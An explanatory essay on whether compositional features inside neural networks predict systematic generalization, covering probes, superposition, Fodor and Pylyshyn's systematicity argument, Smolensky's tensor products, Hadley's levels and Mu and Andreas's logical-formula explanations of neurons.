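# Do compositional features inside neural networks predict systematic generalization?

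## Conjunction units, compositional codes and systematic generalization

Systematic generalization is the ability to deal correctly with the whole range of new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has seen red squares, green squares and green triangles, but never a red triangle, will recognize a red triangle at first sight. Researchers have disputed whether artificial neural networks can do the same, and what they would need inside them to do it, since 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought requires structured representations built from reusable parts.

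Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from training networks, testing them on new combinations and counting their errors. Other researchers have looked inside networks and found components that respond to what look like logical combinations of properties, such as "A and B" or "A but not B". Several very different encodings can produce the same "A and B" component, so finding one does not establish that the network represents A and B separately and has a general way of joining them. Whether it is reasonable to expect the network to handle pairings it has never met depends on which encoding it uses.

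### Neurons, directions and features

In the simplest case, an artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the list of activations in a layer is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs.

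A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as the colour red or the presence of a dog's snout. Sometimes one neuron encodes it. More generally, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain, a feature can correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and a single neuron is then just the special case of a direction along one axis. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as a sum,

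$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_m v_m,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, each $v_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_i$ is the strength with which that feature is present. For a red square, the coefficients for "red" and "square" would be large and those for "green" and "circle" would be zero.

Researchers commonly test whether a layer carries a feature by training a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that takes the layer's activations as input and learns to predict, for example, whether an object is red. A linear probe can only weight the activations, add them up and compare the total with a threshold, so researchers usually infer from its success that the network has already done any complex computation needed to extract the feature.

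To test generalization, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, arrange the possible objects in a grid, with one row per colour and one column per shape, and train on only some of the cells. For example, four colours (red, green, black, white) and four shapes (square, circle, triangle, star) give sixteen combinations. If each colour and each shape occurs in exactly two training cells, the network trains on eight combinations and the other eight are held out. Errors on the held-out combinations cannot be due to an unfamiliar colour or shape, because every colour and shape appears in the training data.

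### Three codes for sixteen objects

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to compare ways neurons might represent objects. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, used Thorpe's examples to clarify what people mean by a "distributed" code. The neurons in these examples are either on or off.

The simplest code has one neuron for each of the sixteen objects. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. Every neuron is a conjunction unit, meaning that it is active only when two or more properties are present together. For example, the red-square neuron fires for red squares but not for red circles or green squares. Its activity perfectly matches the formula "red and square", yet the network has no reusable part for "red". The four neurons for red objects are no more related to one another than to the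 other twelve.

A linear probe can still decode "red" from the local code without error by giving a weight of one to the four neurons for red objects and zero to the rest. Olah uses this case to warn that a probe can decode a feature perfectly even when it seems wrong to say that the network has it.

The trouble becomes visible as soon as one combination is missing. Suppose the probe trains on every object except red triangles. The red-triangle neuron is off throughout, so the training examples contain no information about what weight it should get. When a red triangle finally appears, the only active neuron is one whose weight is arbitrary. (This is generous to the network, too. It assumes that someone has wired up a red-triangle neuron in advance, and a network that had to learn its neurons from examples would have had no red triangles to learn one from.)

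The network could instead have eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, so that a red square activates the "red" and "square" neurons. Olah calls this a compositional code. A probe for "red" trained on red squares, circles and stars will have put its weight on the "red" neuron. A red triangle activates that same neuron, and only its combination of colour and shape is new.

The compositional code has costs, which is one reason not to treat conjunction units as a defect. Show the network a red circle beside a green square, and the neurons for red, green, circle and square all come on, exactly as they would for a green circle beside a red square. The local code keeps the two scenes apart. It also supports choices that the compositional code cannot. Olah's example is a later neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles.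 With separate colour and shape neurons, the weights would have to satisfy

$$b + c > \theta, \quad w + t > \theta, \quad b + t \le \theta, \quad w + c \le \theta,$$

where $b$, $w$, $c$ and $t$ are the weights on black, white, circle and triangle, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Adding the first pair of conditions gives a total above $2\theta$, and adding the second pair gives the same total at or below $2\theta$. No weights will do it. A network with a compositional code therefore needs some conjunction units further on if its task depends on particular pairings, and finding them there says little about whether "red" exists as a separate part earlier.

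Thorpe's dense code uses four on-off neurons, the fewest that can give each object its own pattern, because four such neurons have sixteen possible patterns. No part of a pattern stands for a colour or a shape, and a linear probe can no longer pick out most colours or shapes from the code.

### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that ordering these codes from "local" to "distributed" conflates composition, in which separate features combine to describe an object, with superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons.

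Composition and superposition compete for a layer's capacity. A layer of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the layer needs a different pattern for each of the $2^n$ combinations, so $n$ can be no larger than $m$. The layer can hold up to $2^m$ items if no two ever occur together, but later layers then need a nonlinear step to recover them. This dense code uses all the capacity for superposition, which leaves none for composing patterns from separate parts.

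In practice the competition is less strict, because most combinations never occur. The eight neurons of the compositional code have 256 patterns, but single objects use only sixteen of them, since nothing is red and green at once. A network can use the remaining patterns. In Thorpe's intermediate code, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Colour and shape still compose, but the direction A+B now represents green instead of a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this kind of packing. They trained small networks to compress twenty features into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present all the time, a network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than five along directions that were not quite independent, which caused some interference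 between them.

This possibility is why many researchers stopped interpreting individual neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few elements from a long learned list. Ideally, each element represents one feature. Below, "unit" means either a neuron or one of these learned elements. Because the method favours descriptions with few active elements, the autoencoder may learn one element for "red square" where the original network used two features. A conjunction unit in the autoencoder therefore need not correspond to one in the network.

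Opinion has recently shifted back towards treating neurons as the units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder elements do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one large language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. These findings are encouraging for interpretability, but they don't settle whether the features are compositional, because a neuron whose only job is to represent "red square", as in the local code, still represents a conjunction.

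### From a formula to a prediction

The reasoning that leads from a unit to a forecast about behaviour has four steps, which people rarely spell out:

1. A unit's activity matches a logical formula, such as "red and square".
2. The network therefore has the parts, "red" and "square".
3. It combines those parts by a general operation, which works the same way for every colour and every shape.
4. It will therefore handle held-out combinations.

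Each step needs its own evidence. Evidence that a unit matches a formula comes from recording when the unit fires over a wide range of inputs and comparing the result with a baseline. The baseline matters because several standard methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The risk of a false match presumably grows when a researcher tries many formulas and keeps the best.

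A successful probe does not show that the network has the parts, because it does not rule out the local code. It may show even less than the coloured shapes suggest. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed points on a square, each described by two coordinates, through networks of different widths. A linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network once it had around a hundred neurons. They then tried to predict the activations from the coordinates. In wide networks, the coordinates accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the activations after training with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20 per cent with random weights. The probe could read the coordinates in both cases, even though they explained little of the untrained network's activity. A more direct way to check for "red"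 is to train the probe on some shapes and test it on the others, as in the test that exposed the local code.

A general operation is a stronger claim again. The simplest candidate is addition. Uselis and colleagues call a code linearly factored, or additive, if the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. An additive code obeys equations like

$$u_{\text{red triangle}} = u_{\text{red square}} + u_{\text{green triangle}} - u_{\text{green square}},$$

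so three familiar objects fix the vector of a fourth. One can check the equation on activations. But a researcher who checks it only on objects from the training set has not shown that it holds for the rest. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) makes the point with word2vec, an early system for turning words into vectors. Its vectors have a good deal of compositional structure, and yet the system is a lookup table, in which each word's vector is a separate entry and nothing in the design ties related entries together. Training could arrange fifteen coloured shapes in perfect additive order in such a table and leave the sixteenth anywhere at all.

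Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, stress that a property can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output. Researchers can test whether the network uses the property with a causal intervention, replacing the "red" component with "green" while the network processes a red square and checking whether it then behaves as if the square were green. The result supports a general operation only if the same edit also works for circles, triangles and stars.

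Even then the network may fail on new combinations. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and others in which a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned a task built from recombinable hidden variables. The variables could be read from its activations, but the model did not use them on unfamiliar combinations and failed. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received the variables explicitly as input. So the last step needs a behavioural test on combinations known to be absent from training. This is easy to arrange for a small network trained for the purpose but very hard for a large language model, because outsiders seldom know what was in its training data. Few studies measure both internal structure and generalization. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer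 Language Model* (2026) compares a score for compositional structure inside small models with their accuracy on held-out commands.

The gap between a trained system's internal structure and its behaviour matters most to people who want to predict what the system will do. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that an early paper on reverse-engineering transformers expressed the hope that the work might help anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. An agent's goals are one example. Suppose that training has taught an agent to collect red squares and avoid green circles, and it then encounters a red circle. If the agent values colour and shape separately and adds the two values, an observer who has measured both can predict its choice. If it has one unit for red squares and another for green circles, the observer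 can't predict the choice from measurements of those units, however closely each unit fits its formula.

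## Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard for compositional representation

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn warned that a "red square" unit may have no part that means "red". The warning was part of a larger argument against connectionism, the proposal that thinking consists of activity spreading through networks of simple units. They defended what they called the classical view, that thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols, roughly as in a conventional computer. Their conclusion concerned people and animals, but much of the later literature applies the same standard to artificial networks.

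### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn begin their argument with systematicity, by which they mean that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorize the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is independent of the others. Vocabulary, unlike the understanding of sentences, does resemble a phrase book, since someone can know the word "cat" without ever having heard of a deciduous conifer.

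Fodor and Pylyshyn think systematicity holds for animals too. An animal without it might be able to learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one in which the triangle is larger. They concede that this is an empirical question and bet that such animals are rare. An older argument for structured thought started from productivity, the ability in principle to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that premise as an idealization, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reach the same conclusion from systematicity, using a premise about quite short sentences.

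Their next premise is that the pattern needs an explanation. A connectionist could add a rule that every network with a node for "John loves the girl" also has one for "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that stipulating the pattern doesn't explain what makes minds follow it.

The classical view offers an explanation, which rests on two assumptions:

- Some representations are atomic and others have parts that are themselves representations. The meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they are arranged.
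- Mental processes respond to that structure. One operation can take anything of the form "P and Q" and produce P, however complicated P and Q are.

Suppose English allows sentences of the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a verb. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and anyone who has mastered the pattern can form all four.

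This works only if a word contributes about the same meaning wherever it occurs. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean, for example, is little help with the idiom "kicked the bucket". Paul Smolensky, a connectionist critic of Fodor and Pylyshyn, doubted that networks meet this condition. He suggested that subtracting the representation of "can without coffee" from that of "can with coffee" would leave a different representation of coffee than the same subtraction would for a tree or a man. These representations would share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" has similar but not identical meanings in the two premises, it is hard to see why the conclusion should follow. Requiring both relations to be transitive doesn't help, because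 "furrier than" is also transitive, and we can't infer how turtles compare with Ferraris from the fact that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris.

The same issue arises for directions in a network's activations. An additive code uses the same vector for "red" with every shape. If the "red" direction changes slightly with shape, the code is closer to Smolensky's coffee example. A classifier that only has to separate red from green can presumably work despite a fair amount of variation, but a long chain of inferences could be less robust to it.

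The last premise is that connectionist networks have no constituents of the required kind, unless the network serves as hardware for a classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that it can, since one can build a general-purpose computer out of simple units. Brian McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for their critics. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of cognition, and one that explains it by implementing structured symbols is not an alternative to the classical view.

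### The node labelled "A and B"

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines to show what networks lack. One is a network with nodes labelled "A and B", "A" and "B", wired so that exciting the "A and B" node excites the "A" node. The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. Both machines get from "A and B" to "A", so they behave the same on this example.

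On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a literal part. In the network, only the label has parts. The node itself has none, and neither does the node it sends activation to. The labels also don't affect how the network runs. Shuffling them would leave its transitions unchanged, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the machine that reads them does.

A network can have arbitrary gaps in the inferences it makes. The node for "P and Q and R" has no built-in link to the node for "P and Q", so a designer can connect one to P and leave the other unconnected. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine minds that simplify conjunctions with one, three or five members but not with two, four or six, and minds that simplify only premises they acquired on a Tuesday. A network could model any of these as easily as a person. The tape machine applies one operation to everything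 of the right form, and would need extra machinery to produce such gaps.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered two ways of giving the node internal structure. One is to spread it over many neurons. But the physical parts of a pattern need not mean anything individually, as in Thorpe's dense code, where no single neuron stands for a colour or a shape. The other is to replace the sentence with a set of features, such as {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This becomes ambiguous when there are two facts to represent. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", just as the compositional code was ambiguous with two coloured shapes. More specific features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, can remove the ambiguity, but the number of basic features then approaches the number of sentences, which is astronomical. In addition,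 "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object" have nothing in common except their spelling, so the features don't explain why anyone who can use one can use the other.

The same objection applies today to anyone who labels a unit "A and B" or "A but not B". The formula is the researcher's description, and its having parts is no evidence that the unit has any. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, activity runs from the conjunction to its members, while in an image-recognition network it would usually run from earlier "red" and "square" units to a later "red square" unit. By their standard this is still a causal connection between separate things, so the "red square" unit has no constituents. Knowing that a single "red" unit feeds all the units for red objects still helps predict behaviour, because the network then has at least one reusable part, even if it was trained on no red triangles and so never learned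 a "red triangle" unit. Their objection therefore rules out inferring a unit's parts from its label, but it doesn't show that the parts are missing elsewhere in the network.

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave the most detailed reply, a way to encode structures in a network without reserving a node for each one. He describes a structure as a set of roles with their fillers. In "John loves Mary", John fills the subject role and Mary fills the object role. Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The resulting grid of products is the tensor product, written $f \otimes r$. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

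$$s = f_1 \otimes r_1 + f_2 \otimes r_2 + \dots$$

Two numbers per vector are enough for a small example if we leave out the verb. Let John be $(1, 3)$ and Mary $(4, 1)$, and let the subject role be $(2, 1)$ and the object role $(1, 1)$. Then "John loves Mary" is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 6 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 5 \\ 7 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

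where the first grid binds John to the subject role and the second binds Mary to the object role. For "Mary loves John" the same procedure gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 5 \\ 5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sentences share all their fillers and roles but have different representations. Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary would have given $(5, 4)$ for both.

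Subtracting the second column from the first recovers the subject. For "John loves Mary" this gives $(6-5,\ 7-4) = (1, 3)$, which is John. For "Mary loves John" it gives $(4, 1)$, which is Mary. This works because applying the weights $(1, -1)$ gives $2 - 1 = 1$ for the subject role and $1 - 1 = 0$ for the object role, so the object's filler is multiplied by 0. The weights for recovering the object are $(-1, 2)$. Neither set of weights depends on the fillers, so if the network acquires a vector for Rose, it can bind Rose to either role and recover her with the same weights.

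Smolensky proved that such weights exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two numbers allow at most two independent roles, so giving the verb its own role would require a third number. He also analysed a procedure that needs less computation because it uses the role's own vector as the weights. For "John loves Mary", the subject vector $(2, 1)$ gives $(17, 18)$, which is five times John plus three times Mary, an intrusion of 0.6 relative to John. The intrusion disappears if the role vectors are at right angles and grows as they become more alike.

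Each cell of the grid is a unit in the network, and its activity is the product of the activities of one filler unit and one role unit. Smolensky therefore interprets each cell as representing the conjunction of a filler feature and a role feature. Every unit is a conjunction unit, but the representation as a whole still has a general method of combination.

In the example of the sixteen coloured shapes, suppose each of the four colours has its own neuron, as does each of the four shapes. The tensor product of these two codes is a grid of sixteen neurons, exactly one of which is active for each object. This is the local code in which a probe for "red" failed on red triangles. A network could have these sixteen neurons whether it multiplies colours by shapes or stores sixteen unrelated items, and recordings of its responses to familiar objects can't distinguish the two. Doing so requires tracing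 how the red-triangle neuron gets its input or testing the network on the unfamiliar red triangle.

Multiplication alone doesn't settle the question either. Like the probe, a later layer that reads the sixteen neurons directly can't deal with red triangles until it recovers "red" through an operation like the column subtraction. Smolensky designed his vectors by hand, which left open whether a network would learn such a scheme, but researchers have since found codes of this kind in trained models.

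### Constituents that are not there

Fodor and Pylyshyn's side did not accept tensor products. The dispute was about what it takes for a representation to be "tokened", or actually present. In an example from *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's belief that whales are mammals is a tokening of a mental representation with that meaning. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) required the constituents to be present in the same way. Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997) quotes their condition that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened".

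Written sentences pass this test, since nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". The grid for "John loves Mary" fails it, because its rows are $(6, 5)$ and $(7, 4)$, its columns are $(6, 7)$ and $(5, 4)$, and John's vector $(1, 3)$ is not among them. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that tensor products can represent constituent structure but don't have it. As Aydede reads them, their real concern was that absent constituents can't cause anything, so no process in the network can be sensitive to them.

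They added that a vector has no unique decomposition. The grid above is the sum of John-as-subject and Mary-as-object, but it is also the sum of infinitely many other pairs of grids. Guarini (1996) replies in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that sentences have no unique decomposition either, since "Jack loves Jill" can be cut into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine is built so that it doesn't cut the sentence this way, and a network that implements tensor products likewise has connections that recover the fillers and roles instead of some other pair of summands.

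The causal objection seems weaker than it first sounds. Subtracting the columns gives the subject's vector whatever the subject and object are, so the output varies only with the subject. The four activations physically cause the output, but they have their values because John was bound to the subject role. A process that responds selectively to this fact is sensitive to structure in the sense that matters for prediction. An experimenter could test this by adding $(\text{Mary} - \text{John}) \otimes \text{subject}$ to the grid, which should make the network behave as if it had received "Mary loves Mary".

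Aydede argued that neither side had settled whether processes of this kind could do everything that classical operations do. Fodor and McLaughlin claimed that this was impossible but offered little support beyond asking how else structure could have effects. David Chalmers had reported a network that carried out structure-sensitive operations on representations without explicit parts, but Aydede thought serious technical difficulties remained.

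Tim van Gelder gave the connectionist position its general form by distinguishing two ways a representation can be compositional. In concatenative compositionality, the parts are physically present in the whole, as words are in a sentence. In functional compositionality, the parts need not be present, as long as general and reliable processes can build the whole from them and recover them from it. Gödel numbering, a device from mathematical logic, is functionally compositional. If John is 3 and Mary is 5, we can encode a pair by raising 2 to the subject's number and 3 to the object's, and multiplying the results. "John loves Mary" becomes $2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944$, and "Mary loves John" becomes $2^5 \times 3^3 = 864$. The numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, but factoring it recovers both in the right order.

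According to van Gelder, as Aydede quotes him, the classical and connectionist approaches differ in their "ways of implementing compositional structure", and functionally compositional networks are a real alternative to the language of thought. Aydede disagrees because Fodor and Pylyshyn don't mention concatenation in the two assumptions they use to define the classical approach. He concludes that a network that satisfied both assumptions without explicit parts would be a new kind of classical system.

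What we call such a network matters little for predicting its behaviour, and functional compositionality is probably the more useful standard for that purpose. The key requirement in its definition is that the process be general, and, as with additive codes, success on the combinations in the training set doesn't establish that.

The philosophical dispute was never settled. In *On being systematically connectionist*, Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) wrote that they knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that a network had met the challenge. Fodor (1997) still maintained in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution did not work.

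### What would guarantee systematicity?

Fodor and McLaughlin also made an objection that doesn't depend on tokening. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent "Mary loves John". But he could also wire one that can represent the first sentence if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Connectionism permits systematicity without requiring it, and they thought the classical view does require it.

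Guarini replies that "connectionist architecture" is too broad a target, since it covers nearly any non-classical system made of many parallel units. Tensor products, by contrast, are a specific architecture. Given vectors for John, Mary, loving and the three roles, multiplication and addition will produce every rearrangement, because the operations work the same way whichever filler goes in each role. On this account, tensor products guarantee systematicity just as a grammar does.

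Kenneth Aizawa has argued that classical architecture does not guarantee systematicity either. Suppose a grammar has one rule, that a sentence consists of a subject, "loves" and an object, and that "John" is its only subject and "the girl" its only object. The one sentence it allows, "John loves the girl", has constituents, and its meaning depends on theirs. But a mind that used this grammar could not think that the girl loves John. Aizawa's *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (2020) traces the history of these arguments back to early work by Chomsky and Fodor.

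Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation avoids this result by assuming that "John" and "the girl" belong to one category, the noun phrase, and that the same category fills both positions. They cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object noun phrases differently. That evidence supports the assumption about people, but the assumption doesn't follow from having structured symbols. The classical explanation is therefore incomplete by their own standard, which requires explaining systematicity and not just stipulating it.

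Fodor and Pylyshyn also make a claim about what each theory would lead one to expect, and this claim survives Aizawa's complaint. With shared parts and shared rules, a theorist has to make a special effort to produce a gap in systematicity, while with unrelated nodes gaps are the normal case. This is much weaker than a guarantee of systematicity. Tensor products, like grammars, have to meet certain conditions to be systematic. John must have the same vector in both roles and be allowed in either, and a designer has to build in both conditions. In a network that learns its own representations, they have to come from training. Later attempts to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge therefore focus on training. One example is meta-learning, in which a network practises on a long series of small tasks.

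### Hadley's three levels

In 1994, Robert Hadley asked how far a system's abilities extend beyond the sentences it learned from, rather than which thoughts it can have. Vegner and colleagues explain that he distinguished three levels, based on the positions in which each word appeared in the training sentences. The table gives an example of each level, and each training set after the first includes the one above it.

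| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak systematicity | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" | The combination. Mary has been a subject and John an object. |
| Quasi-systematicity | Also "Jim knows that John loves Mary" | "Jim knows that Mary loves John" | The combination inside an embedded clause. Both words have held the same positions in simple sentences. |
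| Strong systematicity | Also "Jim loves Rose" | "Rose loves John" | The position. Rose has never been a subject in any clause. |

A strongly systematic learner must also handle Rose as the subject of an embedded clause, as in "Jim knows that Rose loves John".

Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is closer to the strong level than it looks. They suppose that someone who learned "John loves the girl" and had never met "the girl" as a subject would still understand "the girl loves John". A network can pass a weak test without being able to do this. For example, a network might have separate input neurons for each word as subject and as object. If Rose occurs only as an object in training, the Rose-as-subject neuron is in the same position as the red-triangle neuron when red triangles are held out. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that feedforward and recurrent networks,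 as researchers were then using them, could not demonstrate strong systematicity. He also thought the debate over concatenative and functional compositionality had missed the critical issue.

Many tests of systematicity are weaker than they look. Vegner and colleagues examined SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands built from thirteen words, which a network must translate into sequences of actions. One version withholds commands at random. Even when 98 per cent of the training commands are removed, each test command without a conjunction still appears in the training data eight times on average, so they suspect that this version requires only weak systematicity. In another version, the network sees one verb only by itself during training and is then tested on longer commands containing that verb, which comes close to requiring strong systematicity. Tests with coloured shapes are weak too.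 Colour always applies to the inside of a shape and never to its outline, so no property appears in a new kind of position, and success on these tests is no evidence about Rose.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Hadley's levels describe behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations. Vegner and colleagues argue that researchers trying to answer the 1988 challenge often overlook this difference, testing whether a network gives correct answers and then drawing conclusions about its internal representations.

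The inference is risky because a task may have a solution that its designers didn't think of. In one task psychologists gave to animals, the animal sees two red shapes and has to choose between a pair of blue shapes and a pair with one red and one blue. The blue pair is correct because its shapes also match in colour, and researchers took success as evidence that the animal grasped the relation "same". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display. Vegner and colleagues describe a similar result with a transformer that Vafa and others trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but the map implied by its predictions contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers forced it to take detours, the share of valid routes fell sharply.

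Suppose only a systematic solution can pass the test. Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that a network that passes has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that researchers must confirm by examining the network. A network that passed without such representations would be an important discovery, because it would directly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge.

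Failure on a sound test is just as ambiguous, because a network may lack systematic representations or may have them and be unable to use them. Vegner and colleagues compare the latter case to a young child who knows that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to look for it. In a system with several components, one may encode subjects and objects well while a later one handles only familiar pairings. The transformer that Kobayashi and others studied seems to have been such a case, since its activations carried the variables it needed for unfamiliar combinations.

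Networks can also fail because of the form their answers must take. In a test called COGS, networks translate English sentences, some with new structures, into logical formulas. Wu and others revised the test without changing what the formulas meant. They removed irrelevant symbols, changed how they numbered the variables, and separated the effects of sentence length from those of nesting. The same kinds of network that had failed on new structures in the original test did much better on the revised one, so at least part of the earlier failure came from the notation.

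## Neurons described by logical formulas

In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a designer chose the label "A and B" for a node. Researchers who study trained networks have to work out the labels, and since 2020 they have had an automatic way to find labels that are logical formulas. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with the single concept that fits it best. Mu and Andreas's search described one neuron, which Network Dissection had labelled "bullring", with a list of sports fields that excluded football fields.

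### How the search works

Mu and Andreas mainly studied a version of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, trained to recognize scenes such as bathrooms and corridors. They examined the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. Each neuron has a separate activation for each region of an image, and these activations show where in the image it fires. They ran the network on images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours and kinds of scene.

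The search has three steps:

1. Pick a threshold that the neuron exceeds on only 0.5 per cent of all pixels. The pixels above it form the neuron's mask, $N$.
2. Compare this mask with the mask of a concept, $C$, by dividing the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one of them. This score is called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(N, C) = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N \cup C|}$$

3. Combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and look for the formula whose mask has the highest score.

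The score is 1 if the two masks coincide and 0 if they have no pixel in common. Here is a made-up example with eight patches of image in place of millions of pixels, based on a formula that Mu and Andreas found for one neuron:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | | |
| Water | yes | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes | |
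| River | | | | yes | | | | |
| Blue | | | | | yes | yes | | yes |

"Water" shares three patches with the neuron, and seven patches belong to at least one of the two, so its score is 3/7, or 0.43. "Water AND NOT blue" drops patches 5 and 6, which leaves three shared patches out of five and raises the score to 3/5, or 0.60. "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" also covers patch 4, so it scores 4/5, or 0.80.

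Trying every formula is impractical because there are about 12 billion ways to chain just three of the 1,105 concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. Mu and Andreas therefore used a beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best resulting formulas, and repeats until it reaches the maximum length. A concept that scores badly alone can still be added later. "Blue" scores 0 in the table, but adding it would improve the score once "water" was in the beam.

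### What the search found

The mean overlap across the layer was 0.059 with one concept per neuron, as in Network Dissection, and rose to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little. For the "bullring" neuron, overlap rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten.

Mu and Andreas then examined a random sample of 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 (69 per cent) had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, and that the other 40 fired for at least some unrelated things. By their count, 50 of the 88 had formulas with obviously related words, such as words for towers. Another 28 responded to something that looked coherent, although the words in their formulas did not belong together. One of these had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and seemed to detect vertical rails, for which the image collection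 had no label. The remaining ten, including the neuron for water that isn't blue, had formulas of the form "L1 AND NOT L2", where L1 and L2 are concepts or formulas.

### Accuracy rises in one task and falls in another

Mu and Andreas also tested whether the network is more accurate when neurons with well-fitting formulas are active. For each neuron, they measured how often the network correctly classified the inputs that activated that neuron. In scene recognition, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with higher overlap scores ($r = 0.31$).

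They repeated the analysis with a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly words, such as "man" in the premise, along with parts of speech and how many words the two sentences shared. This time the correlation was negative and stronger ($r = -0.60$), so the better a formula fitted a neuron, the worse the network tended to do when that neuron was active.

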